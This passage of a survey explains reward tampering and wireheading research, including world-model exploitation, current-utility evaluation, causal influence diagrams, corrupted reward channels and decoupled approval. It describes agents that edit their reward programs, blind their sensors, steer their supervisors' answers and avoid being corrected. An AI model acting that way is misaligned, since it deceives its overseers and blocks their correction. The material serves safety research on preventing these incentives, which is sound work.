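| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 |

At 500,000 steps, the imagined reward was 50 times the recorded reward, while the agent's total reward in tests stayed below 0.05. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, so mainly the absolute gap grew during training. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05, which suggests that the world model in the first maze had seen too few rewards to predict them properly.

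The results come from a preprint by one independent researcher and need replication. They also do not show how much of the gap is due to exploitation, because the world model could instead be overrating every state. In that case, even random actions would have high imagined rewards, so comparing the planner with random actions would help separate the two causes.

Khassanov also claims that a fall in one of the world model's training measures predicts the gap about 50,000 steps in advance, with a correlation of −0.91. But the measure fell steadily throughout training while the gap rose, and any two such trends are strongly correlated. He used a model to estimate that three remedies together would shrink the gap 14-fold, but he has not yet confirmed this by experiment.

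### Do an agent's values have to withstand its search?

Alex Turner, who argues that trained agents do not necessarily want reward, accepts that a planner looking for the highest possible rating will find plans that fool whatever produces the rating. But he thinks an agent with real values would not plan this way. On his account, values guide the search for plans and are not its target, so they do not have to be accurate for every plan the agent could consider.

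He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. If the child cares only about her opinion, any trick that fools her is a success, so she would have to see through every trick the child could invent. A child who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her.

Turner describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions. Someone who likes sweets may reach for one when they see it, or plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry. They would still like sweets if they lost a few of these influences. They usually choose among a few sensible plans, and nothing in their head produces a score that they try to maximize.

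He adds that an agent able to think about its own reasoning would protect itself. An agent that wants to make diamonds, for example, can foresee that searching millions of strange plans for the highest-rated one would probably turn up a plan that only appears to make diamonds. That search would lead to fewer diamonds, so the agent avoids it. In the earlier example, it would compare closer to 100 plans than ten million.

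Critics have questioned whether this agent is really different. Turner sketched a program that proposes changes to a plan and keeps those it predicts will lead to more diamonds. One critic pointed out that this is still a search for plans that score well on an internal evaluation. Turner replied that the program's experience of making diamonds would also shape which plans it proposed, so it would rarely propose attacking its own evaluator. The critic answered that the agent's safety then depends on its training, and that Turner's comparison of the two designs does not explain how to get that training right.

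Another objection is that the agent's values might differ slightly from those its designers intended. Suppose it finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the diamonds, and decides that the results still count. The designers may think it has found a loophole, even though it has not fooled itself. Turner answers that the agent has no incentive to look for such differences, just as a child who prefers mocha does not search for drinks that a latte-loving parent would dislike. This is correct, but a plan can be bad for the designers even if the agent never tried to exploit the difference.

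Turner's argument works better for errors in an agent's values than for errors in its world model. An agent that wants to move a cube does not want to be wrong about its grasp. But if its world model predicts that missed grasps succeed, checking the plan with that model will give the same wrong answer. The agent can only apply general caution, for example by distrusting plans that seem surprisingly good.

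*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* suggests that an agent could include its own search in its world model and predict how often different kinds of search produce false successes. The agent could then base long chains of reasoning only on the best-tested parts of the model.

The post also warns that an agent might know its model is wrong and have no incentive to correct it. Suppose designers deliberately and falsely teach an agent that certain forbidden actions always lead to disaster. The agent later works out that this belief is false and considers correcting it. But it evaluates the correction with its current model, which predicts that a corrected agent would take forbidden actions and cause a disaster. It therefore leaves the false belief in place.

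The Doom experiment doesn't settle the dispute with Turner. Its controller could not reflect on its own errors, and an evolutionary algorithm selected it purely for its imagined score, which is the kind of search that Turner agrees is dangerous. The planner in *Back on Track* is closer to his proposal because it considers only variations on familiar actions. This restriction reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. That planner could not reflect on its search either, so Turner's claim about reflective agents remains untested.

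## Does judging plans by the agent's present values remove the incentive?

Turner's diamond-making agent avoids a reckless search because it foresees that the search would lead to fewer diamonds. Similar foresight can protect a reward function. An agent that considers rewriting its reward function can judge the plan by the reward it would receive afterwards, which makes the plan look excellent, or by how its current function scores the resulting world, which usually makes the plan look bad. The second method, called current-utility evaluation, removes the incentive to change the reward function under fairly clear assumptions. It does not stop an agent from faking the function's inputs, and it can make the agent resist correction.

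### One plan, two calculations

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent of this kind and called it an observation-utility maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the idea with a black box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a reason to hack it, even if the box is intelligent and punishes tampering. If the agent instead runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box before acting, the box is still intact and gives the plan to hack it a low rating. Demski and Garrabrant write that "the problem vanishes" with this change, whereas a capable agent would otherwise work against one defence after another.

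In the earlier notation, θ stands for the settings of the reward program. An ordinary reward-seeker adds up

R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + …

where each state is scored by the settings in force at the time. Current-utility evaluation adds up

R(s₁; θ_now) + R(s₂; θ_now) + …

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with ten dirty patches, cleans one per step, and plans ten steps ahead. At each step, it loses a point for every patch still dirty. If it only cleans, its total is −(9 + 8 + … + 0) = −45.

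The robot's software can also edit the reward program while the wheels and brush are working. Suppose the robot cleans one patch and, in the same step, edits the program so that every floor scores 0, the highest possible score. It then has no reason to clean, so it stops. It would receive 0 at every step, for a total of 0. The present program would score the same plan at −90, because nine patches stay dirty for ten steps. The reward-seeker therefore edits the program, while the robot that judges plans by its present values cleans.

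The present program contains no rule about editing. The −90 comes entirely from the dirt, so the designers don't have to foresee and forbid each way of tampering. The robot can also still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem and propose this solution, while designing the self-rewriting Gödel machine. Omohundro (2008) made the related argument that advanced AI in general will look ahead and choose the changes to itself that best serve its goals. On this view, an agent tends to preserve its goals because a later self with different goals would not pursue the current ones.

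### What the agent expects of its later self

Hibbard turned the argument into a proof. His agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow next, and it judges both by its present utility function. If it preferred to switch to a new policy, that policy would have to do better than the old one after at least one possible observation. This is impossible because the old policy always picks the best available action and next policy.

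The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Without the last assumption, an agent that sees no difference between two policies might switch to the worse one.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed that assumption and compared three kinds of agent. In their model, every action has a part that affects the world and a part that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. The agents differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and which policy they expect to follow then.

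- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present function, but predicts its later actions as if it could not change itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, and it predicts correctly that a changed agent will act differently.

The robot's decision about the edit shows the difference.

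| Agent | Value of cleaning without the edit | Value of cleaning one patch and making the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | −45 | 0 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | −45 | −45 | Either |
| Realistic | −45 | −90 | Leaves the program alone |

The ignorant robot rates editing and not editing equally because it expects to go on cleaning after the edit, so it has no incentive either to tamper or to avoid tampering. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer, which changes its future behaviour just as new code would.

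They prove that it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to install a utility function that gives every situation the maximum utility. With a maximum of 1 per step and a discount factor γ, this gives a total value of 1/(1 − γ), which no plan can exceed. They also prove that changing a self-modification doesn't change the value of the ignorant agent's plan, so an optimal ignorant agent may or may not modify itself.

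Under the third theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after any of them would lower the expected value of its plan. An optimal agent would not do this, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The result holds however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents.

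The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. It assumes that the agent's utility and its predictions about the world do not depend on the modifications themselves, that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that it plans perfectly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues name the assumption about knowledge as the one to relax next, since a real agent would have to learn what happens when it edits itself. They also concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because performance is measured by the same utility function that the agent maximises. The theorem shows that such an agent will not drift away from that function through its own choices, but it does not show that the function was a good one.

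### How to read an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles represent everything else. Arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

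An agent has an incentive to change something only if its action can affect that thing and the change can in turn affect its reward. In the diagram, the thing must therefore lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For the reward-seeking robot, one such path is

action now → reward program later → reward later

Under a second rule, information can affect the reward only through what the robot does next. If the robot asks the office manager which room matters most, its only reason to influence the answer is then to make it more informative.

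Diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For example, if the reward program already gave the maximum reward for every floor, the path above would remain, but the robot would gain nothing by editing the program.

To test the method, Everitt and colleagues use a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

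θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal)

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, so θ_diamond should be +1 and θ_rock −1, but by mistake the agent starts with these values swapped. Passing over a tile that represents the user corrects them. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself. A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

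Current-utility evaluation removes the direct path, because the agent now scores the future with settings that were fixed before it acted. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that this is easiest to build if the agent knows its reward function and can apply it to simulated futures. But a longer path may remain:

action now → reward program later → later action → later state → value under the present program

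A changed program would make the agent act differently, and the present program might rate the results lower, so the agent has a reason to keep the program as it is. It has this reason only if it takes the change into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does so "TI-considering" and one that does not "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with changing goals to undo its own earlier work.

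| Agent in the grid | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips them so that everything earns reward | Rocks and diamonds |
| Present values, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and the setting tiles | Rocks |
| Present values, ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor flips the settings | Diamonds, once corrected |

The last agent reasons like the ignorant agent of 2016. Ignorance was a defect there because the agent might damage itself by accident, but in the grid it lets the user correct the agent. The choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it. The agent that ignores changes also has no reason to seek out the user, so its success in the grid depends on meeting the user during its ordinary work.

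Familiar learning algorithms may already differ in whether they anticipate changes. Q-learning rates an action by assuming that the best-rated action will follow it, so it may ignore changes without being designed to. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it may anticipate changes.

The absence of other incentives depends on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to a missing arrow:

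- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.
- **The reward function carries no information about what will happen next.** Otherwise an agent that anticipates changes might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.
- **The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the later settings.** An agent that valued having certain settings for their own sake would have a direct reason to change them.

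The agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions. All three assumptions could easily fail in a real system. For instance, a commercial robot's code is not really private from the company that sells it.

### Why false pictures need a further step

The robot can also leave its reward program alone and tape a photograph of a spotless floor over its camera. If the program uses only the latest picture, it will count no dirt. Judging the plan by the present program makes no difference, because the plan doesn't change that program. For the same reason, the Gödel machine would use a delusion box even though it judges every rewrite by its present utility. Under the third theorem of 2016, a chess-playing agent would not redefine its utility as 1, but it could still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

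Hibbard's remedy computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers the state of the world from everything it has seen and done, then applies the utility function to that inferred state. If the robot spends its first step taping up the photograph and then stops, its world model predicts that ten patches will stay dirty for ten steps, whatever the camera shows.

| Plan | Reward received | Present program applied to predicted pictures | Present program applied to believed states |
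|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −45 | −45 | −45 |
| Edit the program, clean one patch and stop | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens and stop | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Only the last column ranks cleaning above both kinds of tampering.

Hibbard supports the idea with two small examples. In one, the agent can see a switch that jumps to a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays put. The agent gets 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to replace what it sees, it has an even chance on every step and averages 0.5. If its utility instead compared the guess with the observation, it could use the box to make every guess look right and average 1.

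The agent avoids the box because it needs to see the world to act well. In an office where people keep dropping crumbs, for example, a robot that covers its lens soon loses track of the dirt. Hibbard acknowledges that this motive would disappear if the world were fully predictable and the agent had learned its rules. Further observation would then be useless, so the agent would lose nothing by deceiving itself.

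Hibbard gave examples, not a general proof. Everitt and colleagues worked out the conditions more fully, using a version of the grid in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles. The agent can add fake diamonds that stay in its view as it moves. An agent rewarded for what it sees fills its view with fake diamonds and goes to the goal area. An agent rewarded for what it believes can do better by the designers' standards, because the fakes can be removed and its world model has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see afterwards.

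But a reward function that takes beliefs as input depends on how the agent encodes them. One world model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates such changes may try to prevent updates to its world model, which is a serious drawback if it has to learn. It could instead keep its goals stable by making sure the reward function is updated to match the new encoding. The TI-ignoring version has no incentive to interfere with the world model if the reward function is fixed and the world model is private.

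Another option is to give the reward function the whole history of actions and observations, as in Dewey's agent. If the history shows that the robot has just taped a photograph to its lens, the function can give no reward for the picture. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. Everitt and colleagues admit that designers who know the right moves in that much detail could simply program them. A useful function would have to recognise many ways of succeeding and many ways of tampering.

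Both remedies need evidence that bears on the task. If no observation, past or future, can reveal whether the floor is clean, neither the robot's beliefs nor its history will contain the answer. The beliefs must also be accurate. Hibbard's example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading, but a planner that searches for high ratings will find the mistakes in its model, as the controller in Doom did. Current-utility evaluation does not prevent this.

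### Where do the present values come from?

Unlike an agent that receives its reward from someone or something else, an agent that judges futures by its own function needs a definition of success first. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that what people formally specify could poorly match what they intend.

Basing utility on a learned world model adds a difficulty because designers must describe what they want before they know how the agent will represent it. In Hibbard's scheme, they supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photograph, and the agent matches these to something in its learned model. To apply a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent must find both John Smith and his health in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write workable specifications,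 but he does not discuss how the agent would do the matching.

Dewey proposed that the agent could learn its utility function instead. It starts by assigning a probability to each of a range of candidate functions, then revises those probabilities as it acts and observes. According to the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, it evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to the candidates if that future came about. The calculation therefore depends on the agent's future values again.

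Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to its owner wanting the floor swept and 0.5 to its owner wanting it washed. Sweeping is worth 10 if the owner wants it swept, washing is worth 4 if the owner wants it washed, and the wrong job is worth nothing. If the robot asks a neutral question and obeys the answer, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. It could also ask a leading question that always gets the answer "swept". If its learning rule treats that answer as true, the robot will value this plan at 10. But the owner would give the same answer whichever job they wanted, so the answer is no evidence, and by the robot's present probabilities the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

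*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses when agents that learn their values have an incentive to choose what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. In the robot's case, a better learning rule would discount answers that the robot had steered. That may not be enough if the robot can change what the owner actually wants. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking it. An agent that wants to satisfy human preferences might hand out the drug because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. To rule this out, the utility function has to refer to the preferences people have before the agent influences them, which applies current-utility evaluation to the people as well as the agent. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an agent that froze their preferences would ignore those changes.

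### An agent that guards its mistakes

The second row of the grid table shows the main drawback of a realistic agent. Under its initial settings, a rock in the goal area is worth +1 and a diamond −1. The agent predicts that if it passes the user, it will later collect diamonds, which is a loss under its present settings, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. The same reasoning that stops the robot from giving itself the maximum reward would make it hide from an engineer who came to fix a bug in its dirt detector.

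Everitt, Filan and colleagues list two related problems. A realistic agent that learns its utility function may modify itself to stop learning, because its initial function gives it no reason to want a different one later. It may also remove any tendency to try unfamiliar actions, because it usually expects them to turn out worse than the actions it already favors, even though without exploration it can be stuck with wrong beliefs about the world.

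A commenter on *value learners and wireheading* observed that when an earlier self binds a later one, people call it forward thinking if they approve of the earlier self's values and self-sabotage if they do not. Current-utility evaluation does not distinguish between the two, since it preserves whatever values the agent has at the time, good or bad.

Everitt and colleagues examine several ways to make correction possible. The simplest is to design an agent that ignores future changes, so it accepts updates but does nothing to prepare for them. The others try to ensure that none of the agent's actions can push the learned reward function in a chosen direction.

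In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact about the world and the user's updates as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. The agent never observes the user's wishes, so it can't learn how the user's behaviour relates to them, and the designers have to specify this relationship. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

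In the counterfactual approach, the agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then maximises that function. The agent can learn from experience how updates happen, so the designers don't need to specify the update process. But the agent may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the fixed policy.

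Both agents still have an incentive to gather information, and either might do so by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns in one of these ways but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent will not have tried to prevent this. But their analysis establishes only which incentives are absent from an idealised agent, and they leave practical algorithms and experiments to later work. Learning from feedback that may already be corrupt is a further problem.

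### Can the decision module still rewire the values?

Armstrong's *Superintelligence and wireheading* questions whether a real agent would have the structure that these results assume. An agent that judges plans by its present values still contains Armstrong's separate valuation module V and decision module D. If D becomes very good at predicting V's ratings, perhaps by using the agent's world model or by requesting extra hypothetical plans to test on V, it might choose actions only for the ratings they bring. These could include actions that cause V to give inflated ratings in future or that rewire V directly. D would then have an incentive to protect V so that the high ratings continue.

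The first commenter under the post asks why anyone would train D to care about the quality of future decisions as well as the current one. The commenter does not see how the problem would arise, even if D needs a difficult search to find a good action.

In the robot example, suppose training rewards D for the rating that the current V gives to the chosen plan. Cleaning scores −45 and editing scores −90, so D learns to clean. If training instead rewards D for the total of V's ratings over the next ten steps, including any given after the edit, editing brings a total of 0 and D learns to edit. D is then a hedonistic agent inside a system that was meant to be realistic.

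The 2016 theorem doesn't conflict with Armstrong's argument, because it assumes that the whole agent maximises the realistic value. The commenter is right that a designer can train D on present ratings alone, and Armstrong gives no reason why D would start optimising for future ratings on its own. But a designer could easily build the second version by accident. Standard reinforcement learning credits each action with the reward that follows later, so using V's ratings as the reward in long training episodes would train D to favour actions that raise V's later ratings.

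In the replies, a commenter also objects to using the word "wireheading" for cases in which one module outgrows another. If designers train module A to work with module B and then replace B with something different, the commenter expects bad behaviour and regards this as a general weakness of machine learning. The commenter does think that many systems without a reward signal have real and important analogues of wireheading, but that discussing them productively would require much more precision. Armstrong concluded that good design should avoid these problems, provided the designers take care.

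## Can the feedback be kept out of the agent's reach?

Designers who can't write down an agent's values can let it learn them from feedback, but the agent may then be able to corrupt that feedback. Several designs avoid giving the agent a reason to do this, but they all depend on some part of the feedback process that the agent can't influence.

### Reward as evidence

In the value reinforcement learning of Everitt and Hutter, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Their example is a chess-playing agent. A judge looks at the state of the world, s, and sends the agent its true utility, u*(s). The agent receives

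r = d_s(u*(s))

where d_s is the distortion in that state. If the sensors work, d_s leaves the number unchanged. If the agent has rewired them to report a win every time, d_s turns every number into 1. The delusion box does the same to observations in general.

Like Dewey's value learner, the agent assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions. When it receives a reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that gives s a utility other than r.

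This change achieves nothing by itself. Every remaining candidate gives the state a utility of r, so the agent's expected utility after seeing the reward is also r. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reward-seeker.

Suppose the chess player can either reach a neutral position or lose, and has two candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Utility of neutral position | Utility of losing |
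|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral position is worth 0, and losing without tampering with the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But the agent can lose and set its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second candidate, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and loses on purpose.

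Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward in two ways. B(r | s) is its ordinary forecast, which takes account of any tampering with the sensors. C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give s a utility of r. The two agree when the sensors work. An action is "consistency preserving" if they agree for every reward, in every state the action might lead to:

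B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent can choose only actions that meet this condition. After the rigged loss, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it 1/3, so the agent cannot choose that plan. After an honest loss, both assign it 1/3. The remaining options are the neutral position, valued at 0, and the honest loss, valued at −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose.

The general proof is short. Let C(u) be the agent's present probability for candidate u. The probability it expects to have after acting is

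Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

where the sum runs over all rewards, and C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s a utility of r and 0 otherwise. B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel because they are equal. No permitted action can be expected to push the agent's beliefs in a chosen direction, so the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and the present probabilities of the candidates. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives.

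The condition allows some tampering. Everitt and Hutter write that the agent could also fix its reward at 0, or swap the signs of 1 and −1. By their own definition, it can do this in the neutral position, where the correct reward is 0 anyway and the agent gains nothing by tampering, but not after a loss. After a loss, a reward of 0 has probability 0 under C, and swapping the signs would exchange the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

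### What the agent must already know

This design doesn't require its designers to list the ways of tampering or work out how the agent represents the state of its sensors. But they must supply the candidate utility functions and assign them probabilities that match the agent's reward forecasts whenever the sensors work.

Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating these probabilities from a few states known to be free of distortion. In each such state, the forecast probability of a reward must equal the total probability of the candidates that predict it, which gives a set of equations to solve. Two well-chosen states were enough in a toy model with ten candidates and seven possible rewards. In this model, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors.

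A candidate could also cause trouble by defining utility as whatever number reaches the agent. Like Cohen's proximal model, it would fit every reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such candidates may have too little prior probability to matter, but they do not prove it.

Their results cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They also assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it.

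### When any reward might be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that rewards are accurate. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. This function may differ from state to state. The corruption can come from a faulty sensor, a mistaken supervisor or the agent's own tampering. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

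An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The true reward of each state in the mirror world is 1 minus its original value, and a different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 8 points of true reward over ten steps in one world, it earns 2 in the other. If a perfectly informed agent could earn 10 in either world, the regrets are 2 and 8, and no change in behaviour can bring both below 5. As far as the robot can tell, either the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes could be false.

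Any positive result therefore needs an assumption about the corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that certain states are known to be safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

Even then, treating reward as evidence may not be enough. Suppose there are ten risky states, with true rewards from 0.1 to 1, and two of them may be corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs. That state's true reward may be 0.1 while another's is 1, which gives a regret of 0.9 per step. The agent knows that some rewards may be false but has no evidence about which ones.

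### Letting one state report on another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the reward is false, the agent receives the same false value on every visit, and nothing it observes in other states can contradict that value.

Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen, a hall and a shower, whose true rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The shower corrupts every reward report the robot receives there. The robot knows that at most one of the three places is corrupt, but not which one. The table shows the reward reports it would receive if it could ask about all three places from any of them.

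| Where the robot is | Reported reward of kitchen | Reported reward of hall | Reported reward of shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the diagonal entries, 0.8, 0.5 and 1, so it goes to the shower. From these numbers alone, it can't rule out that the shower really is worth 1. With the full table, the robot can take the majority value in each column. The matching entries from the kitchen and the hall outnumber the shower's, so the robot recovers all three true rewards.

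Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled reinforcement learning. They prove that if at most q reports of a state's reward can be false, the agent can learn the true reward by observing it from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the true reports all agree and form a majority. With only two reports, one of which may be false, the robot could not tell which was true if they disagreed.

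The theorem implies that some kinds of feedback work better than others. Stories about what people value can reach the agent in many states and describe almost any situation. Supervisors can evaluate the shower while the robot is safely in the laboratory. Watching people act is less reliable because the agent mostly learns about states it could soon reach, so it may learn about the corrupt state from too few other states.

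The vote works against faults that depend on where the robot is, such as a short circuit in the shower, but not against a supervisor who is mistaken in the same way in every room. The theorem also requires the agent to know which state it is in, and the corruption to stay fixed. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can change the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box. A robot with such a box could make the reports in all three places false in the same way.

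### Choosing at random among high rewards

The simulations test quantilisation, a fallback for agents that receive only ordinary rewards, rather than decoupled feedback. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If false rewards are rare and high true rewards are common, the agent will probably pick a state whose true reward is high.

The simulated agents moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

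| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 in all three grids but received almost no true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning chooses its actions more randomly, but this barely helped. The quantilising agents did much better on average, though their results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there.

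The threshold should not matter in these grids, because all three values select only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. A random choice among those tiles would earn an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are fairly close to these averages. With one goal the results are lower, especially at the higher thresholds, and the definition of the agent does not explain why.

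### Judging an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the feedback from the action rather than from the state. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its long-term effects. Since the score already covers the future, the agent tries to maximise only its next score and has no reason to set up later opportunities for tampering.

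The agent could still tamper with its feedback when a single action immediately raises the score. To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to score the second. Training then adjusts the probability of the second action according to the score.

Suppose the cleaning robot can either clean, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. The robot currently chooses each option half the time. A standard policy-gradient method updates the robot's preference for tampering by the score times +0.5 if the query is tampering, and by the score times −0.5 if the query is cleaning.

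| Action taken | Query | Score received | Update towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clean | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Clean | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

An ordinary approval agent always asks about the action it takes, so only the top and bottom rows occur. Their average is (−0.5 + 5)/2 = +2.25, and the robot learns to tamper. If the agent draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, all four rows are equally likely. The average is then (−0.5 + 0 − 5.5 + 5)/4 = −0.25, and the robot learns to clean.

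The average would also be −0.25 if nobody could tamper at all. Let π(k) be the probability of query k, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

E[(approval of k + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[approval of k × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

where ∇ log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the agent can't make every action more likely at once. Independence allows c to be split off in this way. If the query were always the action taken, c would be large exactly when the query was tampering. Individual updates can still go the wrong way, as the last row shows, so the guarantee concerns only their average.

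Choosing the action to ask about independently of the action taken is not quite enough in Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. The policy changes during training, and when the agent tampers often, it also asks about tampering often. Queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, though they do not cause them. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to queries the agent rarely makes. In a two-action test, they counted the runs in which the agent preferred the right action more than 80% of the time. The share was 98% with the correction, 15% without it, and zero when the agent asked only about the action it took.

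### Apples and blocks

Uesato and colleagues then trained neural-network agents in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which physical objects carried the feedback. The distance between two blocks represented the score, so the agent could change its score by pushing or throwing the blocks. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that opened a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

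| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

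The 6% in the last row is a rough rate for accidental tampering, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate. But most of the fall from 78% came from switching to short-sighted approval, and decoupling accounted for a smaller part. The ordinary approval agent gathered apples as intended until it came across a block, threw it to raise its score, and then went back to gathering apples.

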